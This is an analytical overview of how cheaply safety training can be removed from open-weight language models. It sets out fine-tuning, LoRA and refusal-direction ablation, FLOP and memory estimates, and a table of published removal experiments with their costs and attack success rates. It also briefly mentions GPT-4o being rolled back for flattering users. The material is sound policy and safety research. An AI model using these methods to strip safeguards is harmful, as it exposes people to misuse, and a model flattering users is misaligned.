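# The compute cost of removing safety training from open-weight language models

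## What safety training adds to a released model, and what removing it means

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers who publish such models usually train them first to refuse harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that other people can undo this training in their own copies for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. The compute cost of removal is the amount of computing this takes, which experimenters report in chip-hours or dollars. It has some influence on debates about whether developers should publish their models and whether governments can control AI through the chips it runs on. The figure means little on its own because it depends on what the experimenters removed and how they checked that it was gone.

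### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text to gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another, until the model can plausibly continue almost any passage. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run for the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Pretraining also supplies most of a model's core knowledge, according to several earlier studies cited by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems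 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, with far less computing and much more human labour. Developers show the model sample answers, or reward the answers they want and penalise the others. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to answer certain requests with a refusal, such as requests for advice on committing a crime.

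Safety training of this kind does not delete what a model learned in pretraining. In an early demonstration, described in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), Henderson, Qi and colleagues trained two finished models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, on ten harmful examples. Both models then answered a wide range of harmful requests that the examples had not covered, including requests for malware. They concluded that the extra training had added no new behaviours and had only removed the guardrails over existing ones. This is an inference from how the models behaved, but it is hard to see how ten examples could have taught either model to write malware.

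### Why published weights stay published

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. OpenAI had acknowledged on the day of release that determined attackers could train away the model's refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

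A hosted model also has filters that screen requests and answers, and its operator can watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off any filter that came with it. Websites that distribute models can delete a dangerous one, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues still consider deletion a real obstacle to casual abusers. A corrected version helps only users who choose to install it.

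Safety training is no more robust in a hosted model. Henderson and colleagues weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using a paid service that lets customers train OpenAI's models without holding the weights. OpenAI could monitor or withdraw that service, and its price does not indicate what hardware someone would need to do the same to a model on their own machine.

### Ways of changing a downloaded model

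Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Most people do it for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to medical notes or a minority language. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the computer has to hold the whole model in memory along with the values computed during training, such as gradients.

LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, while the model's original weights stay frozen. Training so few parameters takes much less memory, so large models can be trained on modest equipment. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a test suite for deliberate changes to open-weight models, cites LoRA as one reason such changes are increasingly accessible.

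Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, so the model fits in less memory but loses some precision. This determines what hardware a person needs, but it does not remove refusals. OpenAI stored most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes.

Weight editing changes a model's weights directly, without training. Its best-known form, refusal-direction ablation or "abliteration", measures the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that difference.

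### Counting refusals

Experimenters test whether the removal worked by giving the modified model a list of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share of those requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it answers as asked, and in removal experiments the "attack" is the modification itself. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a damaged model may neither decline nor give a usable answer. Both rates depend on the judge that sorts the answers, which can be a list of telltale phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

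Whether a model's safety training counts as removed can depend on how its replies are judged. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels, and somebody claims to have removed this training. A tester asks who the killer is in a novel where the gardener did it, and the model answers that it was the butler. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" finds none and records the removal as a success. A judge that checks whether the reply gives away the ending records a failure, because the answer is wrong. If the reply were "I'm sorry to spoil it, but it was the gardener", both verdicts would be reversed.

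Measured attack success rates also depend on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical outputs to eight automated judges from earlier papers. For 520 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to requests that carried a prompt-based attack, the success rate was 1.9% according to one classifier, 7.7% according to another, and 5.0% according to a human annotator with a written guideline. Some of the spread came from errors, such as the second classifier flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from the choice of cutoff. With a judge that rated answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted. The only human annotator was one of the researchers, so the human figure is only a reference point.

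They also ran the eight judges on models that had undergone refusal-direction ablation. Every judge's scores showed ablation to be far more effective than the prompt-based attack, but the margin on the same Llama-3 model ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge.

Searching for refusal phrases makes attacks look more successful than they are. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automated judges with the median verdict of five human raters on 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search overrated the attacks by 0.48 on average. The paper's own judge scores a refusal as 0 and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is. Its average error was close to zero. Later researchers, including Hossain and colleagues, have adopted this judge, but judges still disagree. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares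 seven judges, including this one, on the same answers and reports an agreement score of about 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. A claim that some sum of money brought refusals "to zero" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the judge.

### Compliance, retained ability and added knowledge

People discussing "uncensored" models often conflate three goals that require different work and different amounts of compute. The first is compliance, or getting the model to answer instead of declining. The second is preserving its general ability, so that its answers are useful. The third is giving the model dangerous knowledge that it lacked.

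A model can easily be made to comply with harmful requests in ways that leave its answers nearly useless. Souly and colleagues tested a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards in 43% of cases, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Changing a model's weights, rather than its prompts, can cause the same problem. Hossain and colleagues found that searching only for the most compliant version of a model can turn up versions that score as very harmful but are no longer competent enough to help anyone do harm. They therefore count a modification only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than a tenth.

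The condition is sensible, though one broad test is only a rough guide to any particular skill. Hossain and colleagues report that when MMLU-Pro scores dropped by a tenth or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also dropped in 79% to 89% of cases. A large drop in MMLU-Pro is therefore a good warning of wider damage, but this finding does not show that a model which passes has kept its skill at, say, programming.

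Adding knowledge is a separate task from removing refusals, and OpenAI's researchers treated it that way when they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they first trained the refusals away, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% and could leave scores on a hard science test intact. They then trained the model further to raise its abilities in biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that even with its own training infrastructure, the resulting models stayed below the level it classes as "High" in both fields. This is not independent evidence, because OpenAI set the threshold and its own advisory group reviewed the result.

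In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on text from which they had filtered material on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and military uses). These models had no refusal training and had learned little about the subject, so an attacker would have to teach it to them. They resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, whereas protections added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could also still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Within those limits, teaching a model a new subject took much more training than removing its refusals to discuss a subject it had already learned.

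Most published cost figures are for making a model comply and, in the more careful experiments, for doing so while retaining its abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the better-known removal experiments, all of which set out to undo safety training. In one of them, Lermen and colleagues did this to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of compute. Removal at that cost gives a user access to what the model already knew. How alarming this is depends on the model's pretraining. If it covered dangerous material well, an abuser may need nothing more. Otherwise, the model will comply but provide little useful information on the subject.

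### Why the cost matters for chip governance

Chip governance means rules or technical controls on who may hold AI chips and what they may run on them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy, because chips are physical objects that authorities can find, count and withhold, and a small number of firms dominate their production. These advantages are greatest at large scale. Training a leading model usually takes thousands of chips in one place, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that data centres of that size use too much power and land to stay hidden. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most proposals for monitoring and enforcement assume that training is concentrated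 in this way, but the assumption is weakening as developers learn to spread training over many sites. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, though they concede that specialised models which need little compute could still be dangerous. Controls of this kind might therefore catch someone removing the refusals from a downloaded model if that took a large cluster, but they will not if it takes a few chips for a few hours.

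## How the compute cost of removal is calculated

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of retraining text can estimate in advance how much computing the retraining will take, which largely determines how long a chip must run. The estimate uses a rule of thumb that researchers developed for planning pretraining. It is rough, but the amounts that matter here differ by factors of millions, so an error of a third or even a half changes little. The memory required determines which chips can do the job, and it depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one.

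### Operations per token

In the forward pass, a model turns a passage of text into a prediction of the next token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOP per token (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Training adds a backward pass, which traces the error in the prediction back through the model to find how each weight should change. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the backward pass consists of two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One works out how the error depends on the weights. The other works out how it depends on the activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next. The two passes together take about 6N FLOP per token, so a whole training run takes

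C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP and D is the number of tokens.

The usual source for this rule is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out the part of the computation that grows with passage length, because it is small when the model's width (the number of values that represent each token) is much greater than a twelfth of the passage length. For a question and answer of 1,200 tokens, a twelfth is 100, and large models have widths in the thousands. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for scaling research, adds a term for passage length but keeps the factor of 6.

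D counts a token every time the model processes it, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) multiplies the length of a fine-tuning set by the number of passes over it. The paper also gives a way to estimate the compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Writing the answers takes one forward pass (about 2N per token), comparing them with an unchanged reference copy of the model takes another, and the update takes the standard 6N. Removing refusals this way therefore takes about 10N per token, compared with 6N for training on ready-made examples.

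### What adapters and quantization save

Training a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so there is no need to calculate how they should change. The error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach adapters in earlier ones. The total is therefore about 4N per token, made up of 2N for the forward pass and 2N for sending the error signal back, plus a very small amount for the adapter itself. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, similarly bases its estimate for adapter training on the trainable parameters and adds a factor for the computing that still runs through the frozen ones.

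Training with LoRA adapters takes about a third less arithmetic than full fine-tuning: about 4N floating-point operations per token instead of about 6N, where N is the number of parameters in the model. In *Badllama 3*, a study of removing the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models, Volkov (2024) writes that LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters, and by extension the cost of training, by three to four orders of magnitude. That is right for the number of trainable parameters but not for the arithmetic.

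Training an adapter instead of the full model mainly saves memory. Volkov cites an earlier finding that full fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion parameters takes more than 780 gigabytes (GB), or 12 bytes per parameter. At 16-bit precision, the weights take up only 2 of those bytes. The rest store each weight's gradient and the running averages that guide later updates. With an adapter, the computer stores these extra values only for the few parameters it is training.

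Frozen weights can also be compressed, because training doesn't have to adjust them by tiny amounts. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 to 80 GB of memory with 8-bit weights and at least 35 GB with 4-bit weights. The minimums of 70 GB and 35 GB correspond to one byte and half a byte per parameter. The table applies the same arithmetic to a model with a trillion parameters and shows how many processors with 80 GB of memory it would need.

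| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | about 12 | 840 GB (11 processors) | 12,000 GB (150 processors) |
| Frozen weights at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB (2) | 2,000 GB (25) |
| Frozen weights at 8 bits | 1 | 70 GB (1) | 1,000 GB (13) |
| Frozen weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 35 GB (1) | 500 GB (7) |

The last three rows are minimums because the adapter, its gradients and the activations also take up memory. How much they take up depends on the adapter's size and the length of the examples. A processor with 40 GB could hold the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with only 5 GB left for everything else.

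Quantization does not change the number of multiplications, so the estimate of 4N still holds. Better software can also shorten a run, which lowers the chip-hours and dollar cost but barely reduces the FLOP count, the measure that legal thresholds use. Volkov attributes an eightfold cut in training time to better scheduling of work on the chip, which helps mostly by reducing the time the chip spends waiting for data.

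### Methods that only run the model forward

Refusal-direction ablation measures the model's average activity on two sets of requests and then edits the weights, without any training. Each token requires one forward pass, or 2N FLOP, which is half the compute of adapter training and a third of that of full fine-tuning. The method also doesn't need to store gradients.

Such a run can be short because it only has to estimate two averages. If the requests total 100,000 tokens, the forward passes through a model with 70 billion parameters take 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, could perform these in 45 seconds at its peak rate. The edit then goes through the weights once, which adds little compute.

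Volkov judged that this approach takes less compute than either training method in the same study, and noted that the remaining compute goes to searching for the version of the edit that works best. To compare versions, the experimenter must have the model write test answers with each one. This again takes only forward passes, but a wide search could easily use more compute than the measurement it is meant to improve.

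### A worked example: Llama 3 70B

Meta pretrained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule above, this took

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Volkov reports removing the model's refusals in 45 minutes on one A100. Nvidia rates this chip at 312 trillion operations per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds, so the run took at most

(3.12 × 10^14) × 2,700 = 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

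The first figure is about 7.5 million times the second.

The paper gives the time as 45 minutes in its introduction and 30 minutes in its abstract. The shorter time would lower the upper bound to 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 11 million. No chip sustains its peak rate through a real training run, so the actual compute was lower in either case. The figure of 15 trillion tokens is a round number, but if Meta had used 10% more or fewer, the ratio would change by only about 10%.

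The size of the training data also provides a check on whether 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP is plausible. At 4N, adapter training on this model takes 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the ceiling allows about 3 million tokens. The smaller of Volkov's two datasets held about 5,000 questions with answers. A single pass over it would fit under the ceiling if the examples averaged no more than 600 tokens, which is long for a question and a reply.

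The ratio is similar when measured in chip-hours. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, about 2.8 million times the three-quarters of a chip-hour Volkov used to remove safety training from a different model. Because the models differ and OpenAI used a faster chip, the H100, this comparison supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The ratio of one part in 7.5 million compares removal with pretraining, not with the safety training that removal undoes, which used far less computing than pretraining did. It therefore shows how little computing someone needs to get an unrestricted copy of an expensive model, but it is a poor measure of how the computing needed to remove refusals compares with the computing needed to add them.

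### A worked example: a trillion parameters

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides parts of the network into numerous sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Hugging Carbon* counts only the active parameters of such models, meaning the shared ones plus the experts that a token passes through. The discount can be large. Take a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. Fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens takes

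6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^6) = 9.6 × 10^17 FLOP,

or about 10^18. This is close to the ceiling for the Llama 3 run, and one A100 at its peak rate would finish in 51 minutes. Training an adapter instead would bring the total down to about 6.4 × 10^17. If all trillion parameters were active for every token, full fine-tuning would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 31 times as much.

Activating only some experts for each token does not reduce the memory needed, because successive tokens pass through different experts and the machine has to keep all of them available. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 500 GB. Practical formats take up slightly more, and at the 4.25 bits that OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss-120b, the weights would take up about 530 GB. Seven processors with 80 GB each provide 560 GB, which leaves little room for the adapter and the activations, so eight is more realistic.

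For a model like this, memory determines the minimum hardware. One chip could do the arithmetic in about an hour, but the model does not fit in one chip's memory. Someone with only one or two chips could keep most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copy them to the chips as needed. The constant copying would make the run much slower, and the machine would still need about 500 GB of memory in total.

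If eight processors divide the work evenly, the run takes about six and a half minutes at peak rate and still uses 51 minutes of chip time in total. In the worst case, each processor holds a few layers and sits idle while the others work. The run then takes the full 51 minutes, and the user pays for all eight processors throughout, or 6.8 chip-hours. Either way, the job fits on one large server.

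### Rental prices in late 2026

Most experimenters rent their processors, and prices vary widely between providers. Thunder Compute (2026), a company that rents out processors, compared what providers charged in November 2026 for the 80 GB version of the A100 without a long-term commitment. The table applies three of those rates to the two worked examples. The costs for the larger model are based on renting eight processors for a full hour.

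| Provider | One A100 for an hour | Llama 3 70B: one A100 for 45 minutes | Trillion-parameter model: eight A100s for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunder Compute | $1.09 | $0.82 | $8.72 |
| Amazon Web Services | $3.43 | $2.57 | $27.44 |
| Google Cloud | $5.03 | $3.77 | $40.24 |

The company lists its own 80 GB rate as the lowest it tracked, so the comparison is also an advertisement. Volkov's 2024 estimate of under $2.50 for the 45-minute run implies a rate of up to $3.33 an hour, close to Amazon's rate in the table. At the cheapest rate, a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP if the chip runs at its peak speed, and about a third of that at a third of peak speed. Pretraining Llama 3 70B at the same rate would cost at least $6 million.

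Older dollar estimates are hard to convert into current ones because GPU rental prices have both fallen and risen. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, shows the H100 rental price falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rate for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that GPUs of all types had sold out for renters without a contract.

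According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen a further 35% since January 2026 and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. The firm invests in technology companies, but it took the figures from a separate data provider.

No single market rate can replace these figures. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily price assessments for four newer Nvidia processors in 2026, says that prices vary with the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the structure of the contract. This variation hardly matters for the removal of refusals, since the Llama 3 run would cost only $7.54 even if Google's rate doubled. A shortage of processors could be more of an obstacle than a high price, particularly for someone who needs eight in one machine.

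### Costs that the headline price leaves out

A figure such as $2.50 is the cost of renting hardware for one successful run. It excludes the earlier work needed to make that run succeed, and studies differ in how much of that work they include.

The clearest difference between published figures is whether they include the cost of training examples. Lermen and colleagues reported a budget of under $200, which covered both renting a processor and generating the examples with another model. Volkov's figure of $2.50 includes nothing for examples, because Volkov reused two existing collections, one of them from the Lermen project. The apparent 80-fold drop in cost within a year is therefore partly due to the two figures covering different expenses.

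Failed attempts and the search for good settings can easily cost more than the final run. A poor choice of fine-tuning settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights, can leave the refusals in place or damage the model. Suppose someone needs 40 trials, as some tests of defences allow. At $2.50 each, the trials cost $100 and take 30 hours in total on one A100. At the late-2026 rates above, those 30 hours cost between about $33 and $151. The trials use at most 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is still only about 1/190,000 of the compute used for pretraining.

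The experimenter must also evaluate each trial to learn which one worked. Lermen and colleagues put 886 questions to their modified 70-billion-parameter model. At 500 tokens per answer, this would take 6.2 × 10^16 FLOP, about 7% of the ceiling for the Llama 3 run. Evaluating 40 trials this way would take about three times that ceiling. The evaluations would also take longer than the FLOP count suggests, because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle.

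At this scale, labor costs more than computing. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 answers to catch refusals that an automatic search for phrases had missed. At a minute per answer, this would take nearly 15 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, it would cost about $295, more than their budget for chips and examples. The cost of setting up the training is harder to estimate because the time it takes depends on what the person already knows. If a programmer earns $50 an hour, four hours of work cost $200, as much as 80 training runs at $2.50 each.

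The first person to do the work bears most of these expenses. Volkov notes that the finished adapter is under 100 megabytes and that anyone can add it to their own copy of Llama 3. Someone who does this needs no examples, trials or training run, and pays only for the hardware that runs the model.

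## Fine-tuning experiments that recorded their cost

Most of the prices quoted for removing safety training come from five experiments published between October 2023 and July 2024. In each, researchers fine-tuned a model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, then compared its answers with the original model's. The prices range from less than 50 cents to just under $200. They are not directly comparable, because the researchers paid for different things and used between ten and about 18,000 training examples.

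### A hundred examples or fewer

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations on 100 pairs of harmful questions and answers. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and each run took no more than one GPU-hour. The paper gives no dollar price, but at late-2026 rates an hour on an A100 costs between $1.09 and $5.03.

That GPU-hour was probably split among several processors running for a few minutes each. The team used full fine-tuning on a machine with eight 80 GB A100s, and at 12 bytes per parameter a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 156 GB, more than one A100 can hold. The monetary cost is trivial, but the run needs a larger machine than "one GPU-hour" suggests. Yang and colleagues left the largest Llama 2 model for later because their hardware could not handle it.

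Yang and colleagues tested each model on 200 harmful questions from three categories that the training pairs did not cover. A phrase filter caught the obvious refusals, and people checked the remaining answers. Attack success rates ranged from 0% to 25.5% before the extra training and from 98.0% to 99.5% after it. The two Llama 2 models started at 0%. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make them safe, a thousand times as many as Yang and colleagues used to remove that training.

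The training data consisted of single questions in English, but the change extended to other languages and longer conversations. When the researchers translated the test questions into Chinese and French, two of the modified models answered between 88.0% and 98.5% of them. In longer conversations, the second reply was still unsafe in 28 of 30 cases. This fits the earlier inference that such training makes models refuse less and adds no abilities.

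Training on more pairs raised the attack success rate only slightly. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the rate was 93.0% with 50 pairs, 99.5% with 100, and 100% with 500 or 2,000. The model also scored somewhat lower on a test of truthful answering after training on the larger sets.

On average, the models kept their ordinary abilities. Each model's mean score across six standard tests changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points. Some individual scores changed more. For example, Baichuan 2-7B, a Chinese model, gained 7.9 points in reasoning and lost 6.3 in common sense.

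Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned models on as few as ten examples, in the demonstration described earlier. The well-known price of under $0.20 was for the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave no price for the open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but noted that the ten-example run updated the weights only five times. On a modern chip, that probably takes seconds, less time than loading the model.

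Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the Llama model's attack success rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. Fifty examples raised it to 80.3%, and with a hundred it was 80.0%. This ceiling is lower than the one Yang and colleagues found, but Qi and colleagues also used a stricter judge. They had GPT-4 rate the answers to 330 requests from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives, which meant the answer carried out the request in full. The hundred-example model scored 95.6% when they instead used AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, and searched the answers for refusal phrases. Both the judge and the questions changed, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the gap of nearly 16 points.

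The same study directly compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which uses less memory. With a hundred examples, LoRA reached 80.6% and full fine-tuning reached 80.0%, so the memory savings did not reduce effectiveness on this model.

Qi and colleagues measured capability loss only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its score on a conversation test fell from 8.00 to 7.46 out of 10 after training on a hundred examples. The main evidence that the Llama model's answers remained usable is the judge's rule that only full compliance earned a five.

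### Two budgets of under $200

Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed the refusals from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. They priced their computing at $1.50 per GPU-hour, so the run took at most 133 GPU-hours. Meta had spent 368,640 GPU-hours on pretraining that model, or about $553,000 at the same rate. Pretraining therefore cost at least 2,700 times as much as removal. That ratio is far below the 7.5 million calculated above for Llama 3 70B, partly because Meta used much more computing to train the later model and partly because Gade and colleagues used so many GPU-hours for the removal.

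Accounts of Gade and colleagues' method conflict. They write that they stayed under $200 even without techniques that train only a few parameters. Volkov, describing the same experiment in a later paper of the series, says that they trained an adapter on weights stored at 8 bits, which took tens of hours. The price is the same in both accounts, but the memory required differs. The weights take up 13 GB at 8 bits, whereas full fine-tuning would need about 156 GB. Volkov also says that the training set contained about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs.

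The researchers evaluated the model more carefully than they recorded the compute they used. The refusal rate on AdvBench, measured by searching the answers for refusal phrases, fell from 99.03% to 2.11%. Because AdvBench is repetitive, the researchers also wrote 783 questions of their own and hired three contractors, who judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The modified model complied with about 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of requests for hate speech. Another rater scored the usefulness of each answer, and the modified model's averages were between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful". The modified model did slightly worse on most of eight tests of general ability and slightly better on one.

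Lermen and colleagues used a single processor to apply adapter training to all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and to Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 744 of the 783 questions (95%), and the modified one refused five (0.6%). The model's score after modification rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Mixtral lost less than a point on each.

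The budget of under $200 included the examples, which numbered about 5,000 according to Volkov. The researchers did not state how long the run on the largest model took or how they divided the money. Their $200 and the $200 of Gade and colleagues are both upper limits, so a model five times the size did not necessarily cost the same to modify. Both teams also had support from the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster, so part of each price may be an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the processor time.

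Lermen and colleagues also tested a simple prompt trick on the unmodified models, a comparison that the other experiments lack. The trick lowered refusals on AdvBench to between 35% and 55%, so users could get past roughly half of the refusals without paying for fine-tuning. With the same trick, the modified 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused no requests. Paying for fine-tuning therefore removed the remaining refusals and let users make requests directly, without the trick.

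### Minutes on one processor

Volkov's *Badllama 3* reports two sets of times for removing refusals from Llama 3. With the standard method, a LoRA adapter on quantized weights, removal on one A100 took five minutes and cost under $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The abstract gives shorter times of one minute and 30 minutes, respectively.

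The shorter times may come from newer methods, which according to the paper cut computing time by a further factor of three to five. The drop from five minutes to one fits that claim, but the drop from 45 minutes to 30 is only a factor of 1.5. Volkov does not say which method produced the abstract's times, so the five and 45 minutes are safer to compare with other experiments.

Claims that removal costs a few cents or nothing refer to the smaller model. At late-2026 rates, five minutes on an A100 costs between 9 and 42 cents. Volkov also ran the job in 30 minutes on a T4, an older and slower processor that Google offers free through its online notebook service.

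Volkov measured the effect using HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with an automatic judge. In six categories of request, the standard method raised the smaller model's attack success rates from 0–23% to 86–97%. The larger model's rates rose from 6–40% to 91–100%.

The success rate in the seventh category, copyright, barely changed on the larger model, from 33% to 32%, and fell from 27% to 17% on the smaller one. The copyright test counts a success only if the model reproduces the protected text, which it cannot do unless it has memorised it. In the other categories an attempt is enough, so a program meant as malware counts even if it does not run. If the judge had required working answers in every category, the other rates might have been lower too. Volkov acknowledges that a model with a high attack success rate may write gibberish, and reports only an impression that these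 answers looked reasonably good. Volkov planned a proper comparison of quality for a later version.

The tests of ordinary ability were small. Volkov used shortened versions of six standard tests, which estimate the full score from a sample of questions. The smaller model's score in school mathematics fell from 76.0 to 67.6, a loss of 11%, and the larger model's fell from 91.6 to 87.0. Volkov calls the overall degradation minimal. Some of the change is surely noise, because the smaller model also gained 4.5 points on a common-sense test, which training on harmful questions is unlikely to have caused. Still, both models scored lower in mathematics, as did most of the eight models of Yang and colleagues, though by smaller amounts.

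Another weakness is that Volkov's scores and time estimate for refusal-direction ablation, the weight-editing method, come from different runs. The scores are for modified weights that the method's inventors supplied privately, while the time estimate comes from running the method on other data.

### The recorded costs compared

The table gives the best-documented result from each experiment. "Answered" is the attack success rate and "refused" is the refusal rate, both as scored by that experiment's own judge. Every experiment trained on harmful questions or instructions paired with answers.

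| Experiment | Model | Hardware and time | Stated price | Examples | Before and after | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | A100s, up to 1 GPU-hour | None in dollars | 100 | Answered 0%, then 99.5% | Average of six tests: 55.8, then 55.1 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Five weight updates for 10 examples | None for this model | 10 or 100 | Answered 0.3%, then 50.0% or 80.0% | Not measured on this model |
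| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | At most 133 GPU-hours, from the price | Under $200 | About 18,000 | Refused 99.0%, then 2.1% | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | One processor, time not stated | Under $200, examples included | About 5,000 | Refused 95%, then 0.6% | MMLU: 62%, then 63% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | One A100, 5 minutes | Under $0.50 | About 5,000 or 18,000, reused | Answered 0–23%, then 86–97%, by category | Mathematics: 76.0, then 67.6 |
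| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | One A100, 45 minutes | Under $2.50 | About 5,000 or 18,000, reused | Answered 6–40%, then 91–100%, by category | Mathematics: 91.6, then 87.0 |

Volkov's ranges leave out copyright, and the paper does not say which of the two reused collections the timed runs employed.

The judges differ too much to rank the methods by their final percentages. A refusal rate of 0.6% in one row and an attack success rate of 80.0% in another could describe similar models. The before-and-after comparison within each row is much more reliable, because the researchers asked the same model the same questions and changed only its weights.

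### Questions the experiments cannot answer

This kind of comparison can show that fine-tuning caused the change. As a control, Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama model on a large collection of ordinary instructions with the safety-related examples removed, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on tens of thousands of harmless examples therefore weakened the refusals somewhat, but far less than training on a hundred harmful ones.

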